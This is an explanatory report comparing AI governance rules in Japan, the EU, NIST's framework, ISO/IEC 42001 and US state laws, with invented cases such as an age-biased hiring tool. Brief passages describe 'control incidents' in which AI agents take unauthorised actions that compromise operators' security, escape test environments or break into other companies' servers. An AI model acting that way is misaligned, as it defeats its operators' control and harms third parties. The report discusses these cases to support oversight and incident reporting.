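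Older systems may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. If the software company puts its assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, it can sell the assistant to private customers without writing an Article 9 risk file until it significantly changes the design. This exemption helps makers of machines that stay the same for years more than it helps software companies, which change their products often. It also gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and delay redesigning them.

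The Omnibus simplified the documents for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger firms the EU calls small mid-caps, can use a simplified form for technical documentation once the Commission produces it. More small companies can also use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers don't have to duplicate work. Its template for monitoring plans, which form part of the technical documentation, is due by 2 September 2027, leaving providers of listed systems three months to use it.

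### The EU's publication rule beside Japan's fifth action

For a laboratory with a leading model, the closest comparison is between Japan's guidance and the EU code's chapter on safety and security.

| | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and risk-management policies | Disclose | Full framework to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary |
| Results of tests on a model | Publish a report on each significant release | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary |
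| First version of the policy | No deadline | Before release |
| Review | "Regularly" | At least every 12 months |
| Record of changes | No request | Required, with reasons |
| Withholding information | Businesses may protect privacy and trade secrets | Signatories may remove safeguard details and commercial secrets from summaries |

The G7 and Japan ask for more publication, while the EU code requires a more detailed document. The fictional laboratory's four-sentence policy would fail as an EU framework because it has no risk tiers. A laboratory could send the AI Office a hundred-page document, decide that no public summary is necessary and still comply with the EU code. But it would fall short of the fifth action, which calls for disclosure of governance policies whether or not it is necessary. The laboratory could argue that giving a policy to a regulator counts as disclosure, but that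 reading is as weak here as it is for policies sent to customers in confidence.

The difference is similar for the company that sells the loan assistant. Japan's ministries advise it to publish a governance policy "as necessary". From December 2027, the EU will require it to have far more detailed policies but not to publish them. The public will, however, be able to read its instructions for use.

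A regulator that sees the full documents can find problems that a public summary would leave out, and companies may be franker in private. But the AI Office needs enough qualified staff to read what it receives. The filing also does little for people in Japan, because the AI Office must keep the documents confidential and can share them with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality agreement. A Japanese bank choosing between two models can't get their risk reports from the AI Office, so it depends on what the laboratories publish or agree to show it.

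## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask of an organisation's policies

A Japanese bank that can't see an AI laboratory's EU filings can still ask whether the laboratory follows the NIST framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to Out-Law News, businesses tend to treat ISO/IEC standards as a sign of quality when buying services. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover AI policies in detail, but a company can follow either one without publishing its policy.

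### The four NIST functions

NIST wrote its framework as a list of outcomes that a well-run organisation should reach. The list in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has 72 subcategories under four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, staff training and who is responsible for what.
- Map covers the setting of a particular system, such as its purpose, its users and the people it could harm.
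- Measure covers testing, both before release and regularly afterwards.
- Manage covers decisions, including whether to release the system and what to do when something goes wrong.

NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then Map, but it allows any order once a governance structure is in place. It also lets organisations choose only some of the 72 subcategories, so a buyer should ask a supplier that claims to follow the NIST AI RMF which ones it has worked through.

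The framework's companion Playbook lists suggested actions for each subcategory, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few as they like. The chapter on policies, NIST's *Govern*, has the fullest description of what an AI risk policy should contain. NIST suggests that the policy define its key terms, set standards for data quality and model testing, and state how often staff should monitor and audit each system. NIST also suggests that it protect whistleblowers, include a tested incident plan and cover systems bought from others. NIST warns that without such policies, risk management can become subjective and make risks worse.

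### One risk, from policy to release

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. The tool learned from ten years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred recent graduates. It isn't given applicants' ages, but it gives lower scores to people who graduated long ago, so it rejects older applicants more often. The company's choices and all the numbers below are invented.

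| Subcategory | Subject | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1 | Legal requirements | Lists the age discrimination laws wherever it sells the tool |
| Govern 1.3 | Amount of risk management, given the risk tolerance | Puts the tool in its top risk level, which means full testing |
| Govern 1.4 | Transparent policies for managing risk | Writes down who tests for bias and who sees the results |
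| Govern 2.3 | Executive responsibility | Makes the head of product answerable for the release decision |
| Map 1.5 | Risk tolerance | Decides that the tool may reject qualified people aged 50 or over at most 1.25 times as often as younger ones |
| Map 5.1 | Likelihood and size of each impact | Estimates how many older people will lose the chance of a job |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Compares rejection rates by age |
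| Manage 1.1 | Whether to go ahead | Releases the tool or holds it back |
| Manage 1.4 | Remaining risk to buyers and users | Records the difference that is left between age groups |
| Manage 2.4 | Switching a system off | Names the person who can withdraw the tool |
| Measure 3.3 | Reports and appeals | Lets rejected applicants ask for a person to look again |
| Manage 4.3 | Communication about errors | Tells applicants if a fault led to their rejection |

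The company tests the tool for bias on 4,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters judged qualified. The original tool fails, so the engineers remove the graduation year, retrain the tool and test it again.

| Version | Aged 50 or over, rejected | Under 50, rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 270 of 3,000 (9%) | 2.0 |
| Without graduation year | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 276 of 3,000 (9.2%) | 1.2 |

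As with the loan assistant, the overall rate, about 11% for the original tool, doesn't show the problem. In the Playbook, NIST advises organisations to set acceptable limits for how errors are distributed, and to record the metrics they considered but didn't use. If the company had dropped the age comparison in favour of the overall rate, a reviewer could see that from the record.

The second version's ratio of 1.2 is below the limit of 1.25, but NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.97 to 1.47, so the tool might treat the age groups almost equally or might still be well over the limit. To show with the same confidence that a ratio of 1.2 is really under 1.25, the company would need about 22 times as many applicants.

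The engineers could instead add points to every older applicant's score. NIST warns that such corrections can conflict with laws against disparate treatment, meaning intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. The original fault was closer to disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group.

The head of product now has to make the decision under Manage 1.1. NIST lists the same four responses to a risk as Japan's ministries. The company could hold the tool back for a larger test, or release it with a recruiter checking every rejection. It could also give up on the tool, and the Map chapter of NIST's Playbook discusses alternatives without AI, mostly manual methods. Or the company could accept the result. If 20,000 qualified people aged 50 or over apply each year, an 11% rate means 2,200 wrongful rejections, 360 more than at the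 younger group's rate.

No NIST subcategory specifies the ratio at which the company must stop. Age discrimination law might settle the question for a hiring tool. Many other uses of AI have no such rule, so the company decides based on its own risk tolerance.

### Transparency without a duty to publish

Under Govern 1.4, an organisation establishes its risk management process through "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls". Most of NIST's advice on this subcategory concerns internal paperwork, such as keeping contact details on documents and storing files where staff can find them quickly during an incident, although the word "transparent" could suggest publishing the policies.

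One of NIST's suggested actions is for organisations to establish "policies and processes regarding public disclosure" of their use of AI and of risk material such as impact assessments, audits and test results. Because the suggestion is only to have a policy on disclosure, a company whose policy is to disclose nothing would follow it to the letter, though hardly in spirit. NIST doesn't list the governance policy itself among its examples.

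Some other subcategories involve telling outsiders something. Under Govern 4.2, teams document a system's risks and potential impacts and communicate about the impacts "more broadly". Under Manage 4.3, the organisation tells affected communities about incidents and errors. A rejected applicant might therefore learn that the screening tool had a fault, but not that the company was willing to reject older people 1.25 times as often.

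The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is also voluntary. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. In this one, NIST describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and lists "suggested actions" under the same four functions. These suggestions can encourage a company to publish its policies, but they don't require it to. Some US states refer to the framework in their own laws, which can give it legal weight.

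### What NIST has changed since July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), but NIST has not yet replaced the text. NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation. The framework's main page showed no version 1.1 or 2.0 in June, and in August the online copy carried a notice that a new version was in progress. A supplier that claims to follow version 1.1 or 2.0 should therefore explain which document it means.

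The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion seems to affect Govern 3 most directly. Under that category, organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" and have a diverse team inform their decisions on risk. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, is a less certain case because it doesn't mention climate change. Fairness and bias are not on the White House's list, so the test for age bias under Measure 2.11 could survive, although NIST may change more than it has to.

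NIST has supplemented the framework with new documents. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. It has also worked on "control overlays", which adapt the security controls in its Special Publication 800-53 to threats specific to AI. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*, the NIST researcher Martin Stanley presents the overlays as a way for federal agencies to build on controls they already have.

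The most important addition for disclosure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures.

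The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST is asking developers of very capable systems for some public reporting, which it doesn't clearly do in the framework. But the reporting concerns what went wrong. A laboratory could describe an agent's escape from a test environment in detail without publishing the policy meant to prevent it, and readers couldn't then tell whether staff had broken the policy or the policy had been too weak.

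Further work on incidents is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report's proposals include updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, creating new resources for model developers and clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

On 24 November NIST also asked for public comments on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) could eventually help with one of the framework's weak points. A company can set a limit on how much its model may help an amateur with a dangerous task, but the limit means little without an agreed way to measure that help.

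### ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but an organisation that wants to conform to it must meet all the main clauses, whereas it can choose among NIST's subcategories. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text. There is also a European edition, CEN's *Information technology* (2026).

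The requirements form a cycle. For the company with the screening tool, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers (clause 4.3).
2. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clauses 5.2 and 5.3).
3. The company sets risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, such as the limit of 1.25 (clause 6.1.1).
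4. It assesses what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse (clause 6.1.4).
5. Using those results, it assesses the consequences and likelihood of each risk and compares the risk with its criteria (clause 6.1.2).
6. It chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk, and a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk (clause 6.1.3).
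7. At planned intervals, it audits the system internally and top management reviews it (clauses 9.2 and 9.3).
8. When something fails to meet a requirement, the company corrects it, looks for the cause and checks whether the correction worked (clause 10.2).

The impact assessment in step 4 covers the interests of the people an AI system affects, while the risk assessment covers the company's own. A company could rate age bias as a small risk to itself because few rejected applicants sue. It would still have to document how the bias could affect the applicants and take that into account in the risk assessment.

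The company must design its risk assessments so that repeated ones give consistent and comparable results. If it measured age bias by rejection rates one year and by average scores the next, nobody could tell whether the tool had improved, and an auditor could fairly object.

Internal audits have a similar purpose. The company must choose objective and impartial auditors, report their findings to the relevant managers and keep records. Top management then reviews the audit results, trends in the faults that staff have found, and any changes in what outsiders expect. The company can do all of this without showing any of the documents to outsiders.

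### Who can see the AI policy

Clause 5.2 sets few requirements for what the policy says. It must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting the requirements that apply to it and to continually improving its management system. A policy this short would probably do:

"We make hiring software that employers and applicants can rely on. Management sets measurable AI objectives under this policy every year. We will meet all legal and contractual requirements that apply to our AI systems and continually improve our AI management system."

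The guidance in Annex B adds that a policy should include the principles behind the organisation's AI work and a process for handling exceptions, but organisations don't have to justify leaving that guidance out.

The company must communicate the policy within the organisation. Everyone who works under its control must be aware of it, which would include contractors who label data for the screening tool. For outsiders, the policy must "be available to interested parties, as appropriate".

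An "interested party" is any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it or perceive itself to be affected. A rejected 58-year-old job applicant clearly qualifies. But under clause 4.2 the company decides which interested parties are relevant to its management system and which of their requirements it will address. Under clause 7.4 it also decides what to communicate, when and to whom. The standard sets no test for what is "appropriate". The company could put the policy on its website, send it to employers on request and refuse to show it to applicants, or keep it from all of them if it could give a plausible reason.

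| Document | People inside | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Everyone | Interested parties, "as appropriate" |
| Controls the company has found necessary | Everyone | Interested parties, "as appropriate" |
| Results of the impact assessment | Must be on file | Relevant interested parties, if the company chooses |
| Technical documentation | Must be on file | Whichever groups the company decides need it |
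| Internal audit results | Relevant managers | No request |

This leaves organisations much more discretion than the fifth action of the Hiroshima Code, under which they disclose their governance policies without an "as appropriate". The difference may matter less than it seems, because the short policy above would tell an applicant almost nothing about age bias, even on the company's home page. The limit of 1.25 would be in the risk criteria, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk would be in the treatment records. A customer that wants to know how the company handles bias should ask for those documents as well as the policy.

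### The controls in Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls, in nine groups that run from policies and data to suppliers. The company compares its own list of controls with these to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding each. Part of the company's statement might look like this:

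| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3, a way for staff to report concerns | Included | Engineers may notice bias before managers do |
| A.5.4, impacts on individuals | Included | The tool affects people's chances of a job |
| A.7.4, quality of data | Included | Past hiring decisions may reflect age bias |
| A.8.3, a way for outsiders to report harm | Included | Applicants may see patterns that the tests missed |
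| A.10.3, suppliers | Excluded | The company buys no models, data or AI services |

A company can exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. It is sensible for a firm with no suppliers to exclude the controls on suppliers, but an error in the risk assessment can carry through to the choice of controls. If the company had never thought about graduation dates, it might have rated the risk of bias as low and left out the control that would have uncovered the bias.

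ISO/IEC 42001's controls on informing outsiders are modest. The company must give users the information they need, let outsiders report harm and plan how it will tell users about incidents. Under A.8.5, it must also determine and document its obligations to report information about the system to interested parties. These obligations come from outside the standard, mainly from laws and contracts, so a company that has none could satisfy the control by recording that fact.

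### Certification

An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking a certificate. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* explains that the text contains only the requirements, not the arrangements for certification. The rules for certifiers are in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025.

An auditor reviews the organisation's documents and risk assessment, then checks whether it has put them into practice. For the screening tool, the auditor might check that the company had a written limit for age bias, that staff compared the test results with that limit and that the right manager approved the release. Auditors later carry out surveillance audits to check whether the organisation still conforms, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

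The organisation chooses the scope of its AI management system and doesn't have to include everything it does. It must consider its circumstances and what interested parties require, and document the scope it chooses. If the scope covers only one division, "organisation" in every other requirement means that division, and "top management" means the people who run it. A laboratory could seek a certificate for the team that sells its chatbot to businesses and leave out the team that trains its next model, and its chief executive might have no involvement in the AI policy.

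ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) covers the certifier's independence and competence. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It can teach public courses if it sticks to generic information.

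Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and business, and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

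A transitional rule weakens these requirements for now. A team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three information security audits are enough. The rule was probably unavoidable, since few people could have had the experience when the standard was new. A buyer checking a certificate from this period could reasonably ask who led the audit and what experience they had.

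The provisions on secrecy are stricter. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work, because it is confidential. If the certifier concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without the material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditor used. It must also state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company can say that it has a certified management system, but it can't use the certificate to label its chatbot as certified. It would need a separate product certification scheme to put a mark on the chatbot, although ISO/IEC lets such a scheme draw on the certificate to avoid repeating tests.

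An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a trained external auditor found a working process for managing AI risks, within the scope the company chose. It is weak evidence about a model's safety, because it doesn't show that the model refuses to help with weapons, has a low error rate or has been tested by an outsider at all. A buyer can learn more by asking for the scope and the statement of applicability and checking that both cover the product on sale.

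### Whether a good process can accept a bad result

Like the maker of the triage tool, the software company could loosen its own limit. Suppose it drops the second version of its tool, keeps the original and raises the limit from 1.25 to 2.5. It records that it did this because retraining would delay sales, and a manager accepts the remaining risk. Unless the law forbids it, the company can release the tool and still follow both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, because it has set its criteria, compared the risk with them and obtained approval.

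The definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 make the problem worse. "Effectiveness" means the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the plan allows a ratio of 2.5, a tool with a ratio of 2.0 counts as effective. The duty of continual improvement applies to the management system, so the company could meet it by writing clearer reports on age bias every year while the bias stayed the same.

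The company's freedom has limits. It must commit to meeting applicable requirements, so an auditor who knew that the tool broke age discrimination law would have grounds to object. It must also include the harm to applicants in its impact assessment. But if no law covers a risk, such as a chatbot making lonely users more dependent on it, the company could describe the harm accurately and then accept it.

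Defenders of process standards can reply that no general document could set limits on results. ISO/IEC 42001 covers makers of both spam filters and medical devices, and one acceptable error rate for both would be absurd. Such limits have to come from legislators or from standards for particular products. The lawyer Rauer told Out-Law News that ISO/IEC 42001 uses procedure and structure to reduce existing risks when something goes wrong, and that this approach is common in many areas.

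The better reply is that the process creates evidence that can later be used against the company. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 says that organisations which conform can generate evidence of their responsibility and accountability. If an older applicant sues a company with no process, the company may say that it never knew about the bias, and there may be no document to contradict it. The company in the example has a record of the test result of 2.0, the decision to raise the limit, the commercial reason for it and the manager who approved it. A manager who knows that this record could be used in a lawsuit may hesitate before signing, in which case the process would affect the result after all.

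It could also have the opposite effect, because managers who expect a lawsuit have a reason to write vaguely or to avoid tests whose results they would have to keep. The requirement to retain the results of impact assessments "for a defined period" is only partial protection, because the company defines the period. If it deletes the results after one year and the pattern of rejections is discovered after three, much of the evidence will be gone.

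Later scrutiny also requires somebody who can demand the records. A court or an equality body might be able to get them, but a rejected applicant, a journalist or a customer with little bargaining power can't.

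## What makes each duty binding

A company can ignore a duty until somebody imposes consequences. These may be bad publicity, a lost sale, an official inquiry, a lawsuit, an order or a fine, so even a text labelled non-binding can have some force.

### From reputation to fines

Suppose a laboratory sells access to a leading model in Japan and publishes no AI governance policy. The table shows how each kind of pressure could apply to it.

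| Pressure | How it would reach the laboratory | Japan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Journalists and customers criticise the gap | Possible |
| Procurement and contracts | A buyer makes a policy a condition of the sale | Possible, if the buyer insists |
| Official inquiry and advice | The state asks questions and gives advice | Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, without penalties |
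| Evidence of due care | A court compares the laboratory's conduct with official guidance | Possible, but only after harm |
| Orders | The state tells the laboratory what to change | Proposed, but not for publishing policies |
| Fines or prison | The state punishes defiance | Proposed, but not for publishing policies |

The order is only rough, because a bank that pays the laboratory ¥2 billion a year and threatens to leave may have more influence over it than an official who can fine it ¥100 million.

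A contract can turn guidance into an enforceable promise. If the bank's contract requires the laboratory to publish a policy by 1 April, missing the date is a breach. But only the bank can act on the breach, and it may choose to take a discount instead of insisting on publication. The people whose loan applications the model helps to assess have no rights under the contract.

The Japanese state is also a customer, and on 12 June 2026 it approved new guidelines for buying and using generative AI, according to dig.watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. Each ministry's Chief AI Officer must assess each project's risk and report any that are probably high-risk to an advisory board, along with the planned safeguards and quality checks. Officials can hardly describe those safeguards without the supplier's help, so a laboratory that refuses to explain its own could lose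 the sale. This pressure applies only to laboratories that sell to the government.

Courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the government's AI strategy council and its study group on AI rules, lists the Civil Code's tort rules among the existing laws that cover false AI output and faulty AI products. A claimant who has to prove negligence could cite the *AI Guidelines for Business* as evidence of what a careful developer does. This argument would be stronger against a developer that skipped a safety test than against one that failed to publish a policy, because skipping a test can lead to injury and failing to publish rarely does. The developer could also reply that since March 2026 the guidelines have only encouraged developers to refer to the Hiroshima Code.

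### Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act

Article 16 gives the Japanese state its main means of dealing with AI companies under the present Act. The state collects information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights and interests. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses that use AI commercially to cooperate with government policy. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) states in its summary of the Act that businesses "must cooperate" (*人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*, 2025). Neither article carries a penalty for non-compliance.

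In February 2025, the Japanese government's AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 argued that statutory responsibilities influence companies in Japan and abroad even when breaches carry no penalty. They also wanted a statute to give the government a legal basis for requesting information from companies.

According to 日本時事新聞, a Cabinet Office working group recorded in an outline dated 18 November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The outline doesn't identify the companies or the inquiries. One small firm may have ignored a questionnaire, or several leading laboratories may have refused to explain a serious incident, and these would be very different grounds for a new law. The working group was also arguing for stronger powers, which gave it a reason to mention the lack of cooperation.

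A member of the group raised another weakness of Article 16 at its first meeting on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the minutes, the member said the article assumes that somebody's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether the state should be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. If the laboratory's own tests show that its model can plan an attack on a power grid, nobody's rights have been infringed yet. Another comment at the meeting was that Japan's industry laws apply close to the point of use, so they don't cover developing and testing a model.

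In June 2026, the draft revision of the AI Basic Plan by Japan's government relied on closer cooperation with AI developers and foreign agencies to deal with misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. By November the government had changed course and was planning orders and penalties for what IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying the Kyodo news agency, describes as malicious companies that refuse to talk.

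### The draft amendment

The working group wants new legal duties only for highly capable AI systems, and only for a small set of grave risks. Its outline names cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else. The group rejects both a single law for all AI risks and the regulation of AI development and use as such.

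The amended Act would contain five things:

- a duty to take measures that keep people safe from these risks
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to demand reports
- powers for the state to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates the safety of AI models

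The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News, carrying a Jiji Press report, describes the same main elements and adds that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), another relay of Kyodo, describes the safety measures most clearly. Companies would have to make their systems refuse questions about cyberattack methods or making biological weapons, and stop them from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.

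That last measure fills a gap in earlier law. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 had published a table of AI risks that listed existing laws against deepfakes, discrimination, computer viruses and many other harms. The table listed "none" for only one risk, that people lose control of a generally intelligent AI and it throws society into disorder.

A provider would be covered if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. Foreign services would "naturally" be included. This matters more than it might in the United States because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. A law that covered only domestic companies would put them at a disadvantage. Users would face no penalties. The outline also expresses caution about covering companies that merely build a covered model into their own service, so the software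 company with the loan assistant would probably not have the laboratory's duties.

There is no numerical threshold yet for capability or use. One member of the working group argued that the compute needed for a given ability will keep falling, so the government should also measure what models can do. Companies told the government that they need a clear boundary, and some members agreed that firms will hold back if they can't tell whether they are covered.

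### Penalties for defiance

The working group calls the proposed penalties "indirect". Suppose a laboratory's model gives users working instructions for attacking hospital computers. The laboratory has failed in its safety duty, but the proposal does not penalize that failure. The government first recommends better filters. If the laboratory does nothing, the government orders it to add them, and can punish it only for disobeying the order. A laboratory that always complied at the last moment would never face a penalty, however many harmful answers its model had given by then.

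A breach of the reporting duty seems to be punishable without a prior order, because the outline lists it alongside disobeying an order. If criminals use the model against a hospital, for example, the laboratory might be punished just for failing to report it. The outline is less clear about recommendations. In one passage, ignoring a recommendation is enough for a penalty, but the list of legal provisions mentions only orders. The later reports by Jiji and Kyodo describe a penalty after an order.

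The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, gives a maximum fine of ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals. The outline of 18 November and the Jiji and Kyodo reports on the bill give no amounts, so these figures need to be checked against the bill. Faisal also describes on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, public naming of companies that ignore recommendations or orders, and technical assessments by AISI. Public naming would make reputational harm an official sanction, which might worry a laboratory with corporate customers more than the fine.

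None of the five provisions requires a company to publish its governance or risk-management policy, and the reports would go to the government. One member suggested at the first meeting that Japan might now need a law for some kinds of disclosure, but the outline doesn't require disclosure to the public. If the Diet passed a bill based on the outline, a laboratory could still withhold its policy from the public without breaking the Act. Officials judging its safety measures would probably ask to see the policy, as the EU's AI Office can, but the public would learn no more than it does now.

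The bill isn't law. The government wants to submit it to the Diet early, and Faisal expects it to do so in the ordinary session that opens in January 2027. Until the amended Act takes effect, the state can take no stronger action under the current Act than Article 16 allows.

### What three companies asked for

The working group heard six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI Japan's papers. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the others.

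Anthropic Japan said that voluntary efforts by AI developers are "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. Their binding duties would include reporting serious incidents and writing a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and wanted reports under the Hiroshima Process to count towards the legal reporting duty. Counting these voluntary reports would give them legal weight for the first time in Japan and save money for companies that already write them.

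Google warned against a "rigid" approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover only cases that caused serious damage in Japan. Under that test, if an AI agent broke into a Japanese hospital's network but staff shut it out before it did any damage, the incident would not have to be reported, although near misses are often the best warning a regulator gets. Google also wanted the safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or country and whether or not it releases its model's weights.

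SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, asked that reports contain no more than their purpose requires and that companies not have to hand over trade secrets at excessive cost. It was more concerned that if Japan can't enforce the rules against competing services run from abroad, companies that take precautions in Japan will bear the cost alone.

The working group accepted much of this. In its outline, the group favours consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and no duplicate reporting, and it includes foreign services. It leaves open whether the safety duty begins before release, the point on which Google's position differs most from stricter oversight. A duty to make a model refuse certain questions is hard to meet without testing the model before release, so Google may not get what it wanted even if the bill never mentions that period.

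### The Commission's powers over model providers

In the EU, a company can be fined for the breach itself. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act it can:

- demand documents and information from the provider
- evaluate the model, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code
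- require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk
- require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses a request for information, gives misleading answers or denies access to the model. A company that refused to answer the AI Office, as some companies refused to answer Japan's inquiries, could therefore be fined for the refusal alone.

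The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the company made under the code of practice, which gives the voluntary code some legal weight.

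Fines take time because the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Few or no fines four months after the powers began would therefore be weak evidence that the AI Office is lenient. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet fine providers over many older models.

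National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems under Article 99. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, including those by providers of high-risk systems once their duties apply. The Act doesn't require companies to publish their risk policies, so these fines wouldn't compel them to.

### How voluntary frameworks become law in American states

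California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on their websites and follow it. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. The company must explain in the framework how it takes account of national and international standards. This gives it a reason to use NIST's documents or ISO/IEC 42001, though it doesn't have to adopt either.

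The duty to follow the framework makes the commitments a company writes in it enforceable. If the company writes that 20 outside specialists will test each model for two weeks and then uses five for three days, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A false statement about its compliance can also lead to a penalty. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a breach, so companies have a reason to write vague commitments as well as to act honestly.

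SB 53 also deals with two weaknesses of Japan's request. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't loosen a limit before a release and leave the old text online. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published version, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A company can still set a high tolerance for risk, but it must make that choice public.

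New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought the two closer. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

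Texas doesn't require companies to adopt NIST's Generative AI Profile, but following it can give them a legal defence. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework. Without a defence, it may face a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation it can't correct.

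Because the Texan defence refers to the "latest version" of the NIST profile, its conditions change whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. The White House could therefore affect the defence by telling NIST what to remove.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 an even larger role. As passed, it required organisations that use high-risk systems to have a risk-management policy, and it made those two documents part of the test for whether the policy was reasonable. It also offered a defence to companies that followed one of them and corrected their own violations. But legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and kept debating a replacement, so a company should check the text now in force before relying on that defence.

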